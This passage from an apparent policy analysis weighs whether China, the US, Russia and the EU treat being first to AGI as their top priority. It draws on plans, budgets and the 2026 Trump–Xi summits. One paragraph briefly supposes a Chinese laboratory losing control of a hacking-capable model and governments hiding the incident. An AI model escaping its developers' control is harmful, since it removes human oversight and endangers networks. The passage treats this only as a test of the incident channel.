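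The ministries funded 通用人工智能 in the modest sense of the term. When MIIT made it a focus of a funding round, the ministry grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

A more ambitious tone had appeared by February 2025, when Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak to strong AI and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". "Strong AI" is much closer in meaning to AGI than "general-purpose AI" is. Gao is an influential scientist who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, but he does not decide policy.

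Experts disagree about what the term means in the Five-Year Plan. Triolo translates it as artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI". The plan's next sentence supports her reading, because there the drafters call for 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) to develop alongside models for particular industries, the same contrast that the *People's Daily* had drawn. But Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so there would be no need to explore paths toward them. The drafters probably had something more capable in mind, though not necessarily a machine that matches people at nearly everything.

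Costigan also noticed that the term is missing from the government's March 2026 work report, which sets tasks for one year. She concludes that Beijing regards general AI as worth pursuing but not urgent. If the leaders expected a leap within a year or two and wanted to be first, they would have had to tell their ministries in that report.

### Whether AGI has become central

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the most detailed case that China's leaders want AGI. He argues that Beijing has combined the pursuit of AGI and the practical use of AI in a single strategy, and that people who treat them as separate misunderstand Chinese policy. In his view, wide use of AI brings the growth, revenue and political legitimacy that sustain frontier research, and that research gives the state control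 over a technology that no foreign government can cut off.

Much of Johnson's evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund large models and explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能. Anhui wrote a three-year action plan on the subject, and Inner Mongolia held a competition. In April 2025 Shanghai set up a programme that divided the field into branches such as embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson is right that these were explicit goals and that they spread. The Five-Year Plan uses almost the same phrase as the city of Beijing did three years earlier, so a local research aim has become a national one since he wrote, though the verb is still "explore".

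Johnson's other main evidence is what Xi has said. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting where the leaders hear from an expert and the general secretary then gives instructions. He urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the field and called AI a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. He led another session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Johnson reports that Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". However, 先机 is closer to "early opening". The phrase therefore expresses a wish to get ahead of others, but it does not suggest that whoever is ahead wins for good.

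Xi also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls itself. In the same session he called for companies to lead the work and for AI to upgrade traditional industries. Johnson takes this as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. It could equally be an endorsement of self-reliance, which Xi has demanded in many technologies unrelated to AGI.

Johnson's reading of the national documents is less convincing than his account of the cities. He concludes that with AI Plus the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, but the benchmark is the adoption of devices and agents. In June 2025 MIIT told its officials to plan for general-purpose and industry-specific large models together, and he counts this as AGI entering industrial strategy. That definition of AGI is too broad, because it would mean that nearly every government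 that buys a chatbot is pursuing AGI. He also contradicts himself by quoting the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, from the 2017 national plan and later writing that policy in those years did not use it.

In October 2025 he predicted more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Five months later the congress adopted a plan whose chapters on AI have no figures for computing power or model capability. Local governments, including Chongqing's, have set targets for the use of agents.

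Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. They write that most influential policy advisers there see today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They are unsure whether the top leaders consider AGI desirable, and they found no sign of an investment like the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also called the American story of the race a dangerous fiction. Both want the United States to cooperate with China on safety, which gives them a reason to prefer this conclusion, much as authors at hawkish think tanks have a reason to prefer the opposite one.

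Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) instead describes Chinese companies as competing over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It attributes this partly to Beijing's policy and partly to necessity, because American export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese firms from matching American computing power. A government that could not win a race for the largest models would have good reason to praise practical uses, even if it most wanted to win that race.

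ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 by one estimate, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them over many small data centres and left a lot of them idle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made a similar observation about 2026, and reads the Five-Year Plan as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware by sending work to underused centres and stopping local officials from building wasteful new ones. A government set on a leap would more likely have moved its best chips into one place. It would also have been unlikely to restrict purchases of Nvidia's H200, as China did.

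Even if Johnson is right, his argument doesn't show that being first to AGI is China's main geopolitical priority. He describes AGI as one of two inseparable pillars and denies that China is attempting a "quixotic moonshot". A government that gives equal weight to using AI in factories and hospitals isn't racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, because getting AGI first isn't the main reason for its actions. Johnson also doesn't discuss what trade, territorial claims or good relations with Washington Beijing would give up for AGI. His evidence supports the weaker claims that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its officials want AGI.

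### Where the state's money goes

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry over five years. It was the largest public commitment of early 2025, and ChinaTalk's debaters argue about it. The bank's chairman said that large models were shaping the global political and economic order. But the money comes as loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, and it covers chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks also tend to avoid risk, so they are unlikely to back an experimental path to AGI.

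Separately, Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional support for semiconductor companies. For comparison, Levin and Maas's benchmark for a crash programme, or "sprint", is 0.4% of GDP a year. China's GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so that would be about 560 billion yuan a year.

| Commitment | Billion yuan a year | Share of GDP | Compared with the Apollo peak |
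|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at its peak, scaled to China's economy | 560 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Bank of China's support for the AI industry | 200 | 0.14% | 36% |
| Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI hardware | 127 | 0.09% | 23% |
| Reported chip subsidies, if spread over five years | 100 | 0.07% | 18% |
| The state's earlier AI "megaproject", if spent in one year | 2 | 0.002% | 0.4% |

The four commitments total about 430 billion yuan a year, or three quarters of the benchmark. That is a large effort, even without the $47 billion chip fund of 2024 and spending by provinces and other firms. But hardly any of the money goes specifically to building more capable models. Alibaba's 380 billion yuan over three years is private money for data centres that mostly serve customers. The megaproject did fund research, but it spread about $300 million across dozens of small projects.

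Several state-led funds invested directly in Zhipu AI, a frontier laboratory, in March 2025. ChinaTalk judged the sums to be of the same order as the company's earlier funding, such as $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek had no outside investors then and was funded by its parent company, a hedge fund. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax have since sold shares to the public, so the figures from early 2025 understate what the laboratories can now raise. But the new money came from the stock market, so it reflects demand from investors and doesn't show the Politburo's priorities.

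The state mostly supports AI companies by changing prices. The finance ministry had proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when the government compares bids, according to Charles Sun of Yale in DigiChina's collection. Subsidies reportedly cut power bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because it wanted public contracts. These incentives encourage firms to use Chinese hardware and find paying customers. They give laboratories no particular reason to aim for AGI, and may slow them down if the domestic chips are worse.

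### What the laboratories want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI as openly as their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has spoken of research on superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu, however, had earlier said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

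Wu had given a commercial reason for his interest in AGI in February 2025. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do more than 80% of what people do would create the world's largest industry. A company with this motive would pursue AGI even if there were no rival state and Beijing didn't care about it, and would also have an interest in telling Beijing that AGI mattered.

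China's leaders have met these people but have not visibly adopted their goal. Early in 2025 Liang saw both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Li reportedly discussed the coming work report with him, and the report promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the Party's science commission, said around that time that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" in AI. Such phrases are common in diplomacy, and ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this one as an attempt to calm the Americans.

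In 2023, the Chinese government put political control above the speed of its AI industry. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March but had to wait months for permission to open it to the public. According to Sheehan, the internet regulator blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of that year because it feared for its control over speech online. The delay kept Chinese laboratories from users and revenue just after ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were. The regulator began to simplify the approval procedure in 2024, and the government has embraced AI companies since DeepSeek's success, so it might choose differently today. However, the Five-Year Plan still puts the safety of the regime and its ideology first.

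Beijing, like Washington, could be leaving the race to its companies. In the Five-Year Plan, the congress gave leading firms more freedom to choose technical approaches and to decide how to spend state research money, as a government might if it believed in AGI and trusted Liang to reach it. The argument is weaker for China than for the United States because Chinese firms have much less private money and the government has limited the foreign chips they can bring in. If it were relying on them to win, it would have to give them more money and chips.

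### Signs of a later or hidden sprint

Beijing's language moved slightly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) between the two plans. In August 2025 the State Council asked for "multi-path technology exploration", and in March 2026 the congress asked for paths to 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. The plans also moved from studying the technology for very large computing clusters to studying the case for building them. These small changes came before Claude Mythos, the American model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026.

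Chongqing's AI plan gives some evidence of what officials understood after that. The city's government issued the plan, which runs to 2030 and is based on the national plans, on 31 July 2026. It targets more than 90% adoption of smart devices and agents, the same figure the State Council had set a year earlier, and more than 250 billion yuan in output for the core AI industry. The city's government wants Chongqing to be a centre for applications, so its officials would be among the last to hear of a turn toward AGI. Plans from the cities of Beijing and Shanghai, where the laboratories and the AGI programmes are, would be much better evidence.

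Julian Gewirtz, a China analyst, has suggested that the public emphasis on applications might hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan agrees that nobody can rule this out, but points out that AI Plus is the Party's largest effort to direct China's scarce chips, money, talent and officials' energy. If the leadership secretly wanted these resources for AGI, it would be telling thousands of officials to use them for something else.

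A further difficulty is that the "call-and-response" method depends on publicity, since local officials can't respond to a call they haven't heard. A hidden programme would have to do without the provinces and most investors and rely on a few laboratories, the army and direct funding. It could be a serious project, perhaps as good as DeepSeek's, but probably not a national mobilisation on the scale of Apollo.

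ChinaTalk named two changes that would make it reconsider: a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. The Chinese plans suggest more specific signs to watch for. The government could set a site and a budget for the very large cluster it is now studying whether to build. It could also add AI models to the fields that deserve "extraordinary measures", or use the term 通用人工智能 in the yearly work report, which is next due in March 2027. A transfer of chips from cloud companies to one or two laboratories would be stronger evidence than any change in wording, because it would deprive other users of those chips.

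Most leading Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models, and both plans encourage this. Open release helps adoption at home and abroad, but it also gives every rival a copy. If the laboratories stopped releasing their best models, the reason might be commercial, and Chorzempa notes that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep theirs closed. If all the leading laboratories stopped within a few weeks of each other, and their researchers no longer travelled to conferences, a government order would be the more likely explanation.

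China might also change course by revising the plan. The congress provided for a formal review halfway through the five years. If the leadership decides that the plan needs adjusting, the State Council proposes the changes, the Party centre approves them and the congress's standing committee votes on them. The Politburo can order an emergency effort at any time without this process. But ministries and provinces take their priorities and much of their money from the plan, so an effort that needed all of them would be hard to run while the plan still required them to put AI into farms and clinics.

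## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's planners could list AI beside dozens of other tasks, but the two presidents had only a few hours together and had to choose what to raise. Their main meeting in Beijing lasted two hours and 15 minutes (Asia Times, 2026). Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution counted less than two hours of direct talks in Washington, excluding ceremonies (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chinese leader Xi’s US visit delivers few breakthroughs*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The talks totaled about five hours, including interpreting.

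Trade, unlike AI, had a deadline. In October 2025 the two governments had agreed on a truce in which the United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods and China lifted export controls on rare earths. They did not extend it in May, according to Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. In September they extended it by two months, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*, and it now expires on 10 January 2027. Washington was also dealing with a war. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* called Iran the main national security issue occupying the administration. Beijing had gone into the May meeting hoping to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to get American help in restraining Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). Export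 controls cover AI chips, so at least one of Beijing's aims was related to AI.

### What each side put on record

China's commerce ministry announced its list of trade outcomes from the Beijing summit on 16 May, and the White House published a fact sheet the next day. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) summarises the ministry's list. For the September summit, Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's, and Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) describes the talks. For the Shenzhen summit, the table sets Trump's opening remarks, as Ng reports them, beside the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

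| Meeting | Account | Subjects in order, with what the two sides agreed | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | American fact sheet | Stable relations; Iran (no nuclear weapon, Strait of Hormuz to reopen without tolls); North Korea (to give up nuclear weapons); Boards of Trade and Investment; rare earths (China to address shortages); 200 Boeing aircraft; farm goods ($17 billion a year to 2028, besides soybeans) | Absent |
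| Beijing, May | Chinese trade list | Tariff cuts of equal size, in principle; more trade, including farm goods; American action on barriers to Chinese dairy and seafood | Trade items only |
| Washington, September | American fact sheet | Drugs; fuel supply (a request); pandas; tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way; coal purchases; rare earths (talks continue); stable relations; Iran (no nuclear weapon) and no tolls at sea; arms control (a request); AI | Last |
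| Washington, September | Chinese list of outcomes | Stable relations; hosting of summits; Iran and tolls; wartime alliance; trade, with the $30 billion tariff cuts and the longer truce; drugs; AI; pandas | Seventh of eight |
| Washington, September | Chinese account of the talks | Stable relations; trade; AI; Taiwan; then the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea | Third, before Taiwan |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump's opening remarks | Hormuz; Iran; the Board of Trade; a request to buy more farm goods | Absent |
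| Shenzhen, November | Chinese account of the talks | Stable relations (an action plan to follow); trade; drugs, migrants and online fraud; AI; Taiwan | Fourth of five |

A topic's omission from these lists is weak evidence that it was unimportant. Taiwan clearly mattered, yet the White House left it out of the May fact sheet, as Commersant noted, and out of the September one. Xi warned in Beijing that mishandling the island could lead to conflict between the two powers. Trump had meanwhile put a Taiwan arms package worth some $14 billion on hold and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026).

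The same American fact sheet from May did not mention AI, although the leaders had discussed it. They agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a university centre in Shanghai, wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

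The order in which the accounts list subjects is not much better as evidence. Both Chinese accounts of the talks put Taiwan after AI, but AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, calls Taiwan Xi's key demand. The White House's September list began with deadly drugs and fuel supplies. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) points out that high energy prices could sway voters in the November midterm elections, so the order may reflect what the White House wanted voters to read first.

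The agreements themselves are more informative. The two sides agreed on sums, tonnages and numbers of aircraft for trade, but only on a promise to talk and a line of communication for AI. However, trade is easier to quantify than safety, and the trade figures have proved unreliable. AsiaOne reported that by late November China was on track with its soybean purchases but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases, and that its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

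### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Expectations for September had been higher. In July, Asia Times predicted that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. On the weekend before the summit, Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two teams discussed AI during that weekend's trade consultations.

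The presidents then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which either government could tell the other about AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and wrote that both leaders had agreed to use its new term. Xinhua called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and did not mention any agreement on terminology.

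Bessent said in Sputnik's *美财政部长* (2026) that the channel should let each side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what a warning would have to contain. The comparison is loose because early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch even if the country responsible keeps quiet, whereas a laboratory that loses control of a model may be the only party that knows. An AI channel therefore depends on governments volunteering information, perhaps about their own failures.

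The dialogue has apparently met once. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, counts a September exchange in the United States, chaired by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, as the first session. The White House's promise of a "next exchange" by November fits this account. But the September session took place alongside trade consultations, and officials prepared the second one within the same trade framework, so the dialogue may not really be separate from the trade talks. Still, its chairs are senior enough to show that both governments took it seriously.

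The second session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. About a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he would make AI a focus there and hoped to exchange standards for testing large models (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, which suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

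By early December there was no public sign that the 27 November AI session had taken place. The trade bodies' meetings are better documented. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng, and Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the board's working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The AI session may have been delayed, or the two governments may have held it without announcing it. A delay would suggest that neither side considered the session urgent, but a delay of only a few days would mean very little.

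### Human control of military decisions

In September, Xi asked both countries to keep AI under human control and to use their strengths rather than guard against each other. In Shenzhen he repeated the first request and called for closer coordination on safety risks. He may be worried about accidents. He also has a more self-interested reason, because China has fewer good chips and would gain most if the US stopped guarding against it. Xi could have made these statements whether or not his government wants to be first.

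On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed more specifically that people should always take part in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The governments did not include this in any written statement, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned safety risks and human control but no limits on military systems, so for now the only evidence for the military part is Bessent's statement.

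Centrum.cz also asks whether one person could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Suppose software proposes 500 targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute. The first rule would allow this, but the second would require 500 separate decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

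The idea builds on an understanding Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but it is harder to say what would break it because it is not tied to a single kind of weapon.

Even a strict version of this understanding would restrict how armed forces use AI without slowing anyone who is building a more capable model. Bessent made the same distinction when he told CNBC that the United States was ahead in the "SI race" and had to stay ahead, and that keeping a person involved in major operations had nothing to do with competition. On the same day Trump announced "joint guardrails" and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that put the race for frontier AI above everything could accept the understanding with almost no effect on its laboratories. Such a government might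 even welcome it, since a promise about the use of weapons could calm a rival while development continued.

Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This limit was economic, which fits his dislike of regulation at home. He boasted in the same interview that America was leading by a lot, but he did not say he would refuse rules that let China catch up.

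### The declaration with Putin

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders promised to reform the United Nations and planned to produce more refined fuel. They declared that international courts must respect the immunity of state officials. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

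The declaration does not mention AI, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine or the war with Iran. Trump wanted three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals but did not get them. China has consistently refused such talks because its own arsenal is much smaller. Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The text seems to contain whatever all three could accept without changing their policies, so it is poor evidence of what each valued.

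The missing AI clause is still a little surprising, because the leaders could have added the 2024 understanding on nuclear decisions to the paragraph on nuclear war, and Trump and Xi had apparently agreed on something broader the same day. Perhaps Putin objected, or nobody proposed it. Russia is not a leading developer of frontier models, so a meeting that included him was in any case an unlikely place for the United States and China to settle their AI race.

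### Two readings of the summits

Taken at face value, the summits count against the claim. A leader who put a leap in AI above every other external aim would have good reason to press his main rival about it at each meeting, but the truce, the war and the farm vote repeatedly took priority. Commentators in Chinese state media also emphasized other issues at the Shenzhen meeting. In Global Times (2026), one called trade the anchor of the relationship and another called Taiwan a key issue of the meeting. Neither singled out AI, although the newspaper reported Xi's remarks on it.

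But governments in a race for AI might avoid discussing it, because Washington would not want to bargain over its lead and Beijing would not want to reveal how badly it needed foreign chips. The American rule on renting advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne. That omission is weak evidence of a hidden priority, because the account also left out the trade truce, China's farm commitments and rare earths, and did not name Iran. The omission fits Beijing's general habit of publishing little about disputes, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule in public.

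Anyone who argues that the leaders avoided the subject they valued most must also explain why they talked about AI at all. Both governments chose incidents, testing and human control, which they could discuss without slowing their own AI development. Racing governments would be expected to do this, but so would governments that worry about accidents and have many other things to settle. The reader in the earlier example, whose estimate for Washington had risen to about 20% after the chip rule, should therefore lower it only slightly. If the probability of such summits is 0.6 for a government with the priority and 0.8 for one without it, the new estimate is 0.12 divided by 0.76, or about 16%.

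Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, less than a month before the truce expires. Trump may have made an extension harder with new tariffs of up to 20% on China and 13 other economies, according to a headline in Ámbito. The most useful evidence would be what each leader would give up for an extension. Suppose Xi offers more rare earths in return for an end to the new limits on rented chips. If Trump refused and accepted shortages in American factories, he would be putting the AI lead above trade. If he loosened the rule in exchange for magnets and soybeans, he would be repeating the choice he made with the H20 chip in 2025. Xi would also show his priorities if he settled for lower tariffs and left the chip rule alone.

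The Miami meeting may not produce such a clear choice. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that he expected no great progress there, only stability. If the result is only an extension, with AI again near the end of the list, it would barely help decide between the two readings, because both predict it.

The dialogue could be a better test of the two governments' priorities if it moves from exchanging views to setting limits. A government racing to be first would give up little by agreeing to a shared method for testing models, but a limit on how fast or how large the next models may grow would take away what it wanted most. If Washington and Beijing began to discuss inspecting data centres to verify such a limit, they would at least be considering giving up speed for safety.

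The first serious incident will also test the channel. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model that is better at hacking than any American one. A prompt warning would help Washington protect its networks, but would also reveal how far China had come. A government that wanted above all to be first would be tempted to wait, or to report the damage and hide the capability. An early and detailed warning would be strong evidence that Beijing feared an accident more than losing its lead. Silence would be harder to interpret, because officials also hide accidents out of embarrassment.

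## Russia, Europe and other governments behind the frontier

Almost no country outside the United States and China has a company that could plausibly be first to a leap in AI capability. But if being first is the main geopolitical priority of governments in general, that should also be true of Russia, the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates. The EU is not a state, but it has its own budget and AI law, and a growing role in defence.

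| Government | Main documents | First priority | Public money for AI | What it wants from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | National Security Strategy (2021), AI strategy (2019, under revision) | Preserving the Russian people on paper, the war in Ukraine in the budget | 13.6 billion roubles in 2027, if a proposed increase passes | Wide use of models that no foreigner can switch off |
| European Union | Defence white paper (2025), AI Continent Action Plan (2025) | Defence readiness and competitiveness | Up to €5 billion for large computing sites, with as much again from member states | Computing power in Europe, under European rules |
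| United Kingdom | National Security Strategy and Strategic Defence Review (2025) | Security at home and NATO | About £2 billion over four years | Growth, better weapons and early warning of dangers |
| India | No published security strategy; IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Becoming a developed country by 2047 | About 104 billion rupees over five years | Cheap access and wide adoption |
| United Arab Emirates | National AI strategy to 2031 | An economy that no longer depends on oil | No published total | American chips, and a place as host and investor |

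### Russia and the price of the war

In a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year in 2017, Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). He took most of this back on 26 November 2026, at the AI conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. He said the situation had "changed dramatically" and that having the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority (Pravda.ru, *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow*, 2026). He expected AI to become a public good that was "pointless and impossible to monopolize" (TASS, *IN BRIEF*).

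This contradicts the second part of the claim, that whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage. Putin has an obvious motive for playing down the prize, because his country is far behind, but his proposals are consistent with what he said. He asked for an updated national strategy to 2036 and a plan for spreading AI through the whole economy. He also warned that the most advanced models kept getting more expensive, that their commercial success was far from certain and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)). He would probably worry less about the lenders if he thought the prize was world power.

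The budget shows the same priorities much more clearly. The government's first draft for 2027 gave the federal AI project 8.66 billion roubles, down from 9.15 billion in 2026 (CNews, *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов*, 2026). In November ministers proposed adding 5 billion, for a total of 13.6 billion (Vedomosti, *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%*, 2026). National defence gets a record 17.1 trillion roubles out of 48.74 trillion (UA.News, *Russia’s State Duma approves record defense spending*), more than 1,250 times what the AI project would get even with the increase.

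Defence and security take 44% of Russia's 2027 budget. They took about 38% in 2026, and The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes 2026-28 Budget and Tax Increase Bills* (2025) already called the war a top priority for the Kremlin. A sprint on the scale of Apollo would cost Russia about 990 billion roubles a year, or 0.4% of the official GDP forecast of 248 trillion roubles reported in *Rusia aprobă bugetul pentru 2027-2029, cu cheltuieli militare record* (2026). The AI project would get about one seventy-third of that 990 billion.

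The AI project is a single budget line that leaves out some of Russia's AI effort. Sberbank pays for its own models, and military AI is probably in the classified part of the budget, which may be more than a third of the total. But the wider programme for data and digital government, which includes the AI project, also shrank in the draft, from 169 billion roubles to 147 billion. Prime's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" заложили более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026) lists the draft budget's priorities as social payments, families, defence and security, help for people who fought in Ukraine, and finally national goals, including technological leadership.

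Putin's decision to keep fighting in Ukraine is strong evidence that being first in AI isn't his main aim. Russia started the war, so it wasn't forced to fight as a country under attack would be. After the invasion of February 2022, Western governments and companies cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year. Putin probably expected a short war, so he may not have knowingly accepted these losses at the start, but he has kept fighting for more than four years since they became clear.

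Some evidence points the other way. In November 2025 Putin said that "even entire leading countries" were competing for their own language models (TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*). When he created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, he put the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service on it (Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa*, 2026). He had also told the defence minister to report on further uses of AI for security (CNews' *Путин поручил создать национальный план развития и внедрения ИИ в России*, 2026). The commission's work includes foundation models and computing power, but its central task is to coordinate AI development and adoption across ministries and regions, and Putin's target is economic: AI should add more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030.

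Putin most wants independence from AI developed abroad. He warned in November 2026 that Russia must never again be in a position where someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working". He also worried that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of Russians. In the same speech he admitted that some countries invest far more than Russia does (RIA Novosti Crimea, *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ*, 2026). Officials drafting a new information security doctrine gave it the similar goal of sovereignty in the information sphere, which they defined as the state's ability to build and run its own infrastructure (RBC, *В Совбезе раскрыли детали новой доктрины информационной безопасности*, 2026). Someone with this aim would choose a mediocre Russian model over an excellent foreign one, because they care much more about control than rank.

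### The European Union's computing sites

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper on defence in March 2025, with a plan to mobilise up to €800 billion, mostly from national budgets. The paper focused on the threat from Russia and doubts about American protection. It listed seven areas where Europe lacked military capability, including ammunition, drones and air defence. One area combined AI with quantum technology, cyber operations and electronic warfare. The Commission puts most of its AI policy under competitiveness, its main economic aim.

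The largest item is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres where European companies, universities and public bodies could train and run advanced models. The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026 with up to €10 billion in EU and national money, and expects at least €20 billion from private investors. From the limits per project in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* one can work out the most that the EU itself would pay:

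| Projects | Phase one | Phase two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller sites | 4 × €100 million = €0.4 billion | 4 × €400 million = €1.6 billion | €2 billion |
| Up to three larger sites | 3 × €200 million = €0.6 billion | 3 × €800 million = €2.4 billion | €3 billion |
| All seven | €1 billion | €4 billion | €5 billion |

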